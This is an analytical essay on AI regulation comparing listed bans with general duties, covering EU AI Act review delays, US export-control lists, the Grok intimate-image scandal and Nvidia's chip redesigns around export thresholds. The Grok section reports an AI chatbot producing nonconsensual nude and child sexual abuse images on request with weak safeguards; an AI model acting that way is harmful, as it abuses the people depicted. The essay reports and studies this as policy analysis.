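Most member states at the meeting on the bans saw no need to amend them, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same view of Annex III, and seven wrote to say so. They reasoned that nobody had enough experience, since the bans were only months old, no authority could enforce them yet, and the high-risk duties had not started.

This is a good reason not to judge whether the existing entries work, but a weaker reason not to add missing ones, because a regulator can see that landlords' software is missing from the list without having inspected recruitment software. Experience with the listed uses would still help with the comparison that Article 7 requires, because it is hard to say whether a new use is as risky as the listed ones when nobody has studied how those work under supervision.

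The evidence is thin partly because the law has been delayed. Since the review, legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, so inspectors will probably have little to report before 2029.

The Commission's timetable has a similar problem. The Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would be possible only once they had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. But the bans had already applied for more than fifteen months when it published this. It probably based the analysis on evidence from mid-2025, when they had applied for less than a year.

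The Commission said that its next assessment was due in 2026, but no second review had appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission's AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The office therefore has much more recent material than the first review contained, and the next review will show whether this changes the lists.

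### General-purpose models

General-purpose models were the largest omission from the original lists in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them after ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022.

The EU published the Act in its official journal in July 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission began to enforce them a year later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of these models therefore had no duties under the Act for two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and faced no enforcement for three years and eight months. Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 would add more than two years to both figures, though it would be harsh to expect legislators to have foreseen then what the technology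 would become.

Legislators were lucky that they had not passed the Act by the autumn of 2022. If they had, the Commission could not have added general-purpose models to Annex III, because a delegated act can cover only systems that their makers intend for a listed area. A model that writes software, essays and speeches has no such purpose. Parliament and the Council would have had to amend the law soon after passing it.

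EU lawmakers might have revised the list fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, in July 2026. But most of that law postponed or simplified duties, which firms had reason to welcome. A proposal to put new duties on the world's largest technology companies would probably have taken longer.

### The American list of emerging technologies

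Since August 2018, Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act has required the US government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and to keep the list of them up to date. The Commerce Department must control their export. Another law passed at the same time uses the list to determine which foreign investments companies must report to CFIUS, the committee that screens such investments for security risks.

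Within three months of the law's passage, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had published 14 broad categories with 45 examples, including computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips. It received 246 comments. But *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, found that there was still no finished list almost three years after the law passed. An advisory committee with a new mandate to help identify technologies first met under it in May 2020. The bureau did not ask for comments on foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after the law passed. It suggested none and asked the public how to define the term.

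The bureau did restrict one kind of AI software in January 2020, when it imposed a temporary control on programs for training neural networks to analyse satellite and other geographic images. It renewed the control twice while the government tried to persuade the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, to adopt it, but the group did not reach a consensus. The control expired in January 2023, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, the bureau's record of its work under Section 1758.

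The same record lists 46 controls that the United States adopted together with other countries. Of these, 28 cover chemicals or toxins, and none covers an AI model. The bureau had adopted 36 of the 46 by the end of 2020, and the most recent dates from December 2024. Rafaelof noted that a large batch from June 2020 came out of continuing talks with other governments and seemed unrelated to the categories the bureau had proposed in 2018. The United States might well have adopted those controls without Section 1758.

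A control that did follow from the 2018 notice took almost three years. Rafaelof describes a November 2020 proposal, two years after the notice, to restrict software related to gene editing. The control, on software that can design and build genetic material, took effect in October 2021.

Naming a field of technology is much easier than writing an export control entry that exporters can apply. In August 2026, the government published a new list of 14 critical technologies, including "super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". That phrase is precise enough for a strategy document, but not for a customs officer deciding whether a company needs a licence. An export control has to specify which software it covers, what abilities that software has, and how to distinguish it from the harmless software that companies sell every day.

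The unfinished list also failed to give firms the certainty people expect from lists. Rafaelof reports that investors became wary of companies whose technology might later be controlled. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020, and nobody could say how many of those deals CFIUS should have reviewed. The committee could still intervene without a list. In May 2020, it stopped a California maker of robotic suits from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors, although the bureau had only proposed robotics as a category.

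### Lack of staff or lack of will

Staff shortages may explain part of the American delay. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the bureau's export administration office had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. It processed 53% more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013. The bureau's total budget roughly doubled, but more than half of its new positions went to a separate office that protects technology supply chains. The bureau had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016.

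Yet the bureau added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, up from 185 in 2013. It also imposed its controls on advanced AI chips during these years, though its record of Section 1758 controls does not include them. So the government could write new entries when it considered them urgent enough, and it often preferred to restrict named companies. Rafaelof found the reasons for the delay unclear and suggested that Congress might ask Commerce's inspector general to investigate. The GAO's later figures make a staff shortage a more plausible explanation, but they also suggest that the emerging-technology list had low priority.

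### Procedure, evidence and will

A list can be slow to change for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If the procedure is slow, legislators can shorten objection periods or let officials make more changes without a new law. If officials lack the evidence to decide, a faster procedure achieves little, and requiring firms to report incidents would help more. Neither remedy works if the government has the power and the evidence but does not want to act.

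The model of list costs included only the time between revisions and the time each revision takes to become binding. Waiting for evidence adds further delay. In the example with four new harmful uses a year, each extra year of waiting would add $40 million a year to the cost of the list, however often officials revised it. Thin evidence would also make a general duty harder to enforce, since a regulator must show that a harm was foreseeable, but firms would have to act on what they knew in the meantime.

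The causes in the table are judgements from the public record, and some delays clearly had more than one.

| Change | Measured delay | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First EU review of both lists | More than 9 months past its deadline | **Slow procedure.** The Commission had gathered its evidence by July 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 years 8 months from ChatGPT's release, and another year until enforcement | **Slow procedure.** Legislators agreed to act but had to finish the Act and phase it in |
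| US control on software for building genetic material | 2 years 11 months from the first notice | **Slow procedure.** The bureau took two years to turn a broad category into a proposed rule |
| Adding companion and therapy chatbots to Annex III | At least 16 months since the Commission heard the concern, with no decision | **Thin evidence**, and then slow procedure, because they probably need a new area |
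| Adding tenant screening and debt collection to Annex III | At least 16 months, with no decision | **Thin evidence**, and perhaps some unwillingness, since Article 7 allows action on documented concerns |
| Lasting US control on AI image-analysis software | None more than 8 years after the law, as the temporary control lapsed after 3 years | **Unwillingness.** Other governments did not agree, and the United States did not continue alone |
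| US list of foundational technologies | 2 years from the law to the first request for comments | **Unclear.** The bureau had few staff, other priorities and no settled definition |

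## One harm under two kinds of law: AI-made intimate images

The EU has added to the AI Act's bans only once, within a year of the scandal that prompted the change. In late December 2025, the chatbot Grok gained a picture-editing feature on X, the social network that Grok's developer, xAI, had bought that March. Users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. No ban in the AI Act clearly covered this, but X already had a general duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to assess and reduce the risks of its service. The European Commission opened a case under that duty while legislators wrote a new ban. This is the closest thing AI regulation has to a direct comparison of bans and general duties, because the Commission and legislators were responding to the same harm from the same firm in the same months.

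### How the episode unfolded

Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, describes how users could tag the @grok account in a post on X and ask for a picture, which Grok both made and posted there. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok made and X spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

| Date | Under general duties | Bans and offences |
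|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Grok's picture editing starts on X | |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
| 15 January | Ofcom notes X's statement that it has blocked intimate edits by the @grok account | 57 members of the European Parliament ask for a ban |
| 26 January | The Commission opens its DSA investigation | |
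| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation | |
| 6 February | | Creating such images, or asking for them, becomes a crime in the UK |
| 7 May | | Parliament and Council agree on an EU ban |
| 16 June | | Parliament approves it |
| 27 July | | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case | |
| 2 December | | The EU ban starts to apply |

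X at first only warned that users who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. It later admitted lapses in xAI's safeguards and restricted the @grok account. According to Yaşar, as of 14 January X had announced no change to the chatbot or model features that let users make explicit images.

### Why the existing bans did not apply

Two of the AI Act's original bans came closest to covering AI-made intimate images. Article 5(1)(a) forbids manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids exploiting a person's age, disability or social situation to the same end. Both bans concern people whom a system pushes into harmful behaviour. When a man asks Grok to undress a colleague, the system hasn't pushed him into that decision, and the colleague hasn't made any decision. The picture may deceive people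 who see it, but the ban on deceptive techniques would apply only if the deception led them into a harmful decision.

The Commission's guidelines also treat the first ban, on deceptive techniques, as much more limited in scope than the separate obligation to label deepfakes, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

At a parliamentary hearing in January, members asked whether existing law already banned "nudification" apps. *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* (Andrews) reports that the Commission official Prabhat Agarwal replied only that an outright ban might be a matter for the AI Act. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, wrote that nobody had envisioned such a ban. Member states in particular had found bans "almost toxic", and only a massive scandal across several countries would have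 made them consider one. In its yearly review, published in May, the Commission treated these systems as a potential gap.

The rest of the Act offered victims little. Labelling a fake nude does not stop anyone from making or viewing it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have an open-ended duty to manage systemic risks, but Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, point out that the code of practice lets developers decide whether intimate images are among the risks they assess. The gap in the list of prohibitions therefore explains only part of the failure, because the Act also had a general duty that might have covered the harm, but developers could interpret it to exclude that harm.

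### Why the Digital Services Act applied to X

Article 34 of the DSA covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. They must identify and assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, use and "related systems". These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. They must do this every year and before launching a feature that could critically change their risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms.

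Neither article mentions image editing, and the legislators were thinking mostly of recommendation and advertising systems, but the duty was still easy to apply to Grok. Before launch, X should have asked what people would do with a free tool that alters any photograph on request. DeepNude, an app that undressed pictures of women, had caused an outcry in 2019, so this misuse was easy to foresee. X could then have tried such requests itself and held the feature back until Grok refused them. Seck and Maier think the large number of images makes it more than likely that X never carried out a good-faith assessment.

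X has assessed its own risks in three yearly reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none of them covered Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that it had the problem under control and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item".

X might argue that its duty does not cover Grok because Grok is a separate product. The DSA does not define "related system". Yaşar thinks Grok probably is one, since users reach it through a tab on X and can post its pictures directly, but sees some uncertainty because lawmakers wrote the DSA with third-party content in mind. Vergnolle argues more firmly that X should have assessed Grok, which comes in three variants, either as part of X's own service or as a related system.

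The duty's scope left out other products that cause the same harm. A website that makes a fake nude from a photograph and returns it only to the person who uploaded it is not a very large platform, and Grok's own site was not one as of January. The Commission can reach stand-alone apps, but not websites, through app stores. Agarwal said the Commission had asked Apple and Google about their app stores' policies on nudification apps, which it regards as a systemic risk.

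The DSA also depends on lists in other laws, which determine what content is illegal. Child sexual abuse material is illegal throughout the EU. Intimate images of adults made without consent are illegal in many member states but not yet all, and an EU directive will require the rest to criminalise making and publishing them from 2027. The duty is broader where it covers gender-based violence and well-being, because a platform has to consider those risks even if the images are lawful.

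### What the European investigations have produced

In its DSA investigation, the European Commission is mainly examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk report before launch, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Ten months later, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. X agreed to corrective measures in July, but these were in response to a €120 million fine from the end of 2025, before the Grok case began, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

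Agarwal told the hearing that companies rarely fight such cases on the substance and instead argue over "whether we have used the right procedural vehicles in doing this". A case against Meta over scam advertisements suggests how long such cases can take. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At the same pace, the Grok case would reach that stage around September 2028, but it could well go faster because much of the evidence was public and nobody doubts that child sexual abuse material is illegal.

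The Commission can have some effect before it reaches a final decision. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that during the investigation it can impose measures if X does not change enough, or accept commitments from the company. Agarwal also said that the Commission had asked for safeguards before it opened the case. A national authority can order the removal of a single unlawful picture under Article 9 of the DSA, and a platform can comply within hours, but this helps one victim at a time, and only after somebody has published the image.

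Data protection authorities could use a second general law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to photographs of identifiable people, whatever the size of the company that processes them, so it can cover stand-alone apps as well as platforms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system that falls outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. Authorities opened GDPR investigations into X almost immediately, according to Seck and Maier, but none appears to have announced a result by early December.

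### How the British duties performed

The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content had applied for nine months when Grok's picture editing began. Services that let users share content must assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to stop people encountering the worst kinds, and remove any illegal material swiftly once they know about it. The Act names intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material among the worst kinds, so here too a list defines part of a general duty's scope.

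Ofcom moved quickly at first, opening its investigation a week after it contacted X (Ofcom, 2026). It sent legally binding requests for information the following week. In February and March, Ofcom staff tested X and Grok from accounts the regulator controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

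Progress since then has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that by 14 October the regulator had not issued even a provisional notice, the step before a final decision. It had set aside the part of the case on protecting children from harmful content, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom also noticed that some pornography on X was reaching users who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this at once when Ofcom raised it, but the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the investigation.

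Ofcom could not investigate how the stand-alone version of Grok creates illegal images, including explicit images made from photographs of real women. The Act does not cover a chatbot if users talk only to it, it does not search the web, and it cannot produce pornography. If it can produce pornography, the provider must check users' ages, so Ofcom was considering whether xAI kept children away from explicit images. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had no such limit. It is investigating whether both X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. It too appears to have announced no outcome.

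Britain also turned to a specific prohibition. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime. Parliament had also passed an offence of creating such images without consent or requesting their creation, so ministers needed only to bring it into force. They did so on 6 February, about six weeks after Grok's new feature appeared. The offence applies to the person who types the request, wherever they type it, but it does not directly require xAI to build a better filter.

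The general duty is becoming more specific too. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### Comparing the delays

The EU's listed ban took effect a little over eleven months after picture editing launched. By then, enforcement under the DSA had already taken about as long, with no sign of a decision. The list did slightly better on these dates, but they are weak evidence for preferring lists.

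The count starts late, since Grok had offered a "spicy mode" for months before the scandal and DeepNude appeared in 2019. Measured from DeepNude, the list took more than seven years to cover the harm. The lag was also shorter because the Commission happened to have proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, so legislators could add the ban to it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports a first political deal as early as March. In June, the European Parliament passed the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators would probably have taken much longer without that bill and without pictures of abused children in the news, and a tenant whom software unfairly rejects cannot count on either.

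The enforcement lag may also be unusual. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less. X also seems to have been particularly careless. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A more careful platform might have assessed a similar feature and dropped it, in which case the general duty would have worked without anyone outside the company knowing.

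X restricted the @grok account about three weeks after the launch, before the Commission opened its case and long before the ban. Regulators, legislators and newspapers were all demanding the restriction, so this one case cannot separate the effect of the legal duty from that of the publicity. Both laws were untested at the beginning of December, because the Commission had not decided its case and the ban was only days old.

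The case does support two narrower conclusions. A general duty that clearly covers a harm can fail to prevent it, as happened when X launched the feature while the duty was in force. Legislators can also extend a list of bans in less than a year if they want to badly enough, even when they had previously found bans politically toxic.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or only firmer enforcement of existing ones. Firmer enforcement might have been enough for Grok on X, but it would not have been enough for apps and websites outside the DSA, where the new ban makes the most difference.

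### The duty inside the new ban

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds one ban on intimate images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent and another on child sexual abuse material. Both cover systems intended to make such material and general tools that could foreseeably make it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

An app advertised as a way to undress classmates is plainly intended to make such images. An inspector can establish this from the advertisement, without assessing how good the app's filters are. This part of the ban works as supporters of lists hope, and it covers products that the DSA's risk duties mostly miss.

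Under the safeguards test, by contrast, the developer of a photo editor that can erase objects and fill in the background must ask whether people could use it to erase clothes. If they could do so repeatedly without altering the software, the developer must prevent it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the regulation's preamble, lists possible measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The developer must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. These duties resemble those in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, but they cover a single harm and apply to developers of any size.

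A regulator using the ban against Grok would therefore have to prove that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, much as it would under the DSA. This might be fairly easy, because the preamble judges safeguards against the state of the art, and a legal complaint that Vergnolle cites accuses xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails". The comparison would be less useful if the whole industry had weak filters.

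The ban may not lead to faster action on X either. Under the preamble, AI built into a very large platform is assessed first through the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits. The Commission can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards, but it may use information obtained under one law for the other only if the company agrees. X might therefore be able to stop it from reusing ten months of evidence.

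Seck and Maier criticised the drafts in March for giving too little detail about which measures would be sufficient. They wanted developers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for outside experts to test the claims. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's position at that stage exempted systems with "effective" measures to prevent users from making such images. No safeguard stops every image, as Seck and Maier note, so a strict reading of "effective" might have banned almost every image generator. The final wording, "reasonable and adequate", avoids this but is vaguer, and the preamble does not specify how far safeguards must reduce the likelihood of such images. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, has pointed out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover the new bans.

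AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated decisions, worried about the opposite error and argued that developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or "jailbreaks" their system, particularly if they release it as open source and can no longer control it. The final text partly reflects this view. A developer's duties after misuse depend on how it released the system, and misuse that requires significant technical modification does not count against it. But developers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, which would presumably include a jailbreak that is already circulating online. The preamble does not define how much retraining of an open model counts as significant modification.

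A tool that makes explicit pictures of real adults remains lawful if those adults consent, and its developer should provide a reliable way to collect and show their consent. Seck and Maier warn that such checks could endanger the privacy of vulnerable people, including sex workers.

Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material. An employee who gets a nude picture by accident does not break the ban, nor does a firm that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work.

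### Underwear and swimwear

The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or of intimate parts, which the preamble lists as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. Seck and Maier had pointed to this gap in the drafts, and it stayed in the final text. Many of the pictures Grok made showed women in bikinis, and these could cause great harm without falling under the ban. A fake picture of a politician in a thong might count, because it exposes the buttocks, but one in an ordinary swimsuit would not.

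Legislators had reasons to stop there. Clothes shops offer software that shows customers how they would look in a garment, and the preamble mentions such try-on tools as lawful. The preamble also defends the ban as a closely tailored limit on free expression. To cover the bikini pictures but not the try-on tools, the ban would have needed a test of humiliation or sexual intent, and regulators would have had to judge each picture in context.

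The DSA can cover more than the ban, because X has to assess the risk of gender-based violence and harm to well-being whether or not a picture shows intimate parts. X's restriction in January also went further than the ban, since it applied to pictures of real people in revealing clothing. But the DSA's risk duties do not apply to a small stand-alone app. If such an app only puts strangers into bikinis, its developer would probably breach neither law, although the women pictured might still have a claim under data protection or privacy law.

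## How firms stay outside a list

A developer whose app only edits images to put strangers in bikinis can stay outside the EU's ban on intimate images without changing anything. Most firms have to do more. Some use *lawful redesign*, changing a product until the list no longer covers it. Others use *relabelling*, changing only how they describe the product or its use. A firm that sells a covered product anyway and hopes nobody finds out commits a *plain violation*.

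These practices need different remedies, though critics tend to call them all evasion. Regulators can rewrite a list entry to cover a product redesigned to avoid it, but that won't stop smugglers, who are already breaking the law.

Some redesigns achieve what legislators wanted, as when a carmaker builds a cleaner engine to get under an emissions limit. A redesign defeats a law only if what the law measures differs from the danger, so that a firm can lower the measurement without much reducing the danger. A better measure would close such a gap. Other gaps come from listing itself and would remain whatever officials measured. The American chip rules, which officials have rewritten several times since 2022, contain examples of both kinds of gap.

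### The A800 and the interconnect test

The first American rule on AI chips, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its *total processing performance* had to be at least 4,800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out how to calculate the second figure, which comes down to:

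total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying that rate by the bit length puts fast, rough arithmetic and slow, precise arithmetic on one scale. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

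Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions and needed a licence for China. Within weeks, Chinese distributors were advertising the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* relays reports that its other main specifications were the same or virtually unchanged. The A800's total processing performance was still 4,992, but the new control did not cover it because it exchanged data too slowly to meet the first condition.

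Nvidia broke no rule. Its spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. A government letter had restricted the A100 in August, and production of the A800 began in the third quarter, before the rule came out, so Nvidia had a substitute ready.

Nvidia later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800. The slower links made it somewhat worse for training large models, because developers train them on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. But programmers can reduce the idle time by having the chips calculate while the data moves. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used such techniques on a few thousand H800s.

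*Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China by October 2023. Four Chinese internet companies spent about $1 billion on roughly 100,000 A800s that August, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Nvidia has three more AI chips for China, circumventing US bans again*.

This gap came from a poor measure. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chipmaker could avoid it by getting under one of them, and could choose the one that mattered least to its customers. If officials had used only total processing performance, which was already in the rule, they would have covered the A800 from the start.

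### What the 2023 measures caught and missed

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect condition and kept the limit of 4,800. The revision took effect on 17 November, just over thirteen months after the first rule, and covered both the A800 and the H800.

Officials also expected buyers to respond by combining larger numbers of smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a second measure:

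performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Suppose Nvidia had split the A100's design into three smaller chips. Each would have a total processing performance of about 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order three times as many. But each would also have a third of the area, so its performance density would match the A100's, at about 6.0. The revised rule would have covered all three, because it applied to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

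Under a looser tier, exporters could ship weaker data-centre chips to China if they notified the Bureau and it did not object. This tier covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below this tier.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
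|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| **Total processing performance** | **4,992** | **4,992** | **2,368** |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| **Performance density** | **6.0** | **6.0** | **2.9** |
| Data exchange with other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Within the 2022 limits? | No | Yes | Yes |
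| Within the 2023 limits? | No | No | Yes |

The H20 is 32 points under the limit of 2,400, and its density is a little under 3.2. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists figures for two related chips that are just below other limits. The L20 has a density of 3.13, and the L2 scores 1,544, just under 1,600. In late October, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules". Sixteen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported with some surprise, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, that Nvidia had found a way to do so.

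Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. Training is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, but running a finished model is often limited by memory bandwidth, because a chip that writes text for one user has to read through the model again for every word or part of a word. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can read the same model 48 times. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage over the H100 in running language models at more than 20%, although its total processing performance is about 15% of the H100's.

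How much this gap mattered depends on what the rule was for. The Bureau was most concerned about chips for training advanced models, and the 2023 limits worked fairly well for that purpose. Nvidia could get under them only by giving up most of the chip's training power, and the H20 is poor at training. The limits worked badly for AI computing in general, which became more important as companies used more of their computing to run models that reason at length. Officials could also have measured memory bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues point out matters a great deal for AI. But every list of measures leaves something out, and a good chip designer will make the chip strong in whatever the list omits.

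### Smuggling

Aarne and Petrie (2025) conclude in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the 2023 revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. This seems right for training chips but not for the H20, which Nvidia could sell in China until April 2025, when the US government stopped sales by letter without changing the limits. Officials let sales resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

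Smuggling had begun before the revision. In June 2023, an Nvidia AI chip cost $20,000 on China's underground market, twice the retail price, according to Tech Wire Asia. But the revision increased the incentive to smuggle, because a company that could still legally buy an A800 had little reason to pay double for a smuggled A100. Some growth in smuggling is therefore a sign that the list had begun to cover the right chips.

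The methods can be elaborate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to fill a site so that inspectors would not notice the real ones were gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

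Rewording the list would not have prevented this, because the chips were already on it, and a smuggler would have ignored a general duty just as readily. The Bureau needs more capacity to check. Avellar and Grunewald blame its small budget and outdated technology, and suggest that private auditors could do some of the checks. They also suggest estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a trusted server. Responsibility is hard to establish after a resale, because Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's conduct only if they know that it intends to divert the chips. They are not allowed to ignore warning signs, but a chain of small foreign resellers can hide many of those signs.

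### The chip rules in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security added memory bandwidth to its China licensing policy in January 2026, more than two years after the H20 appeared. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider case by case whether to license sales to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Their default had been to refuse. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, so the Bureau added the bandwidth limit as part of a large relaxation of its policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the most powerful chip in the United States had 23.6 times the total processing performance of the best chip exportable under the earlier limits, and that allowing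 H200 exports would reduce this ratio to 3.54.

One condition deals directly with redesign. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* notes that this effectively rules out models made only for China, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just within the limits. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export, which makes it harder to misstate what a chip can do. The drawback of requiring earlier American sales is that a new chip cannot qualify even if it is weaker than the H200 in every respect.

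A case-by-case policy gives officials a lot of discretion. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal". By November, Kessler had been pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

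Chinese companies had meanwhile found that they could rent American chips instead of redesigning or smuggling them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. The list covered these chips, but it controlled where they went and not who used them, and they never entered China.

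The Bureau of Industry and Security knew by October 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. That month, it cited reports of the practice and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules. A control took effect about three years later, on 19 November 2026. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, about as much as 760 H200s provide. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

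Part of this delay was political, and a better measure of chips would not have closed the gap sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official whom TechSpot quotes, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end".

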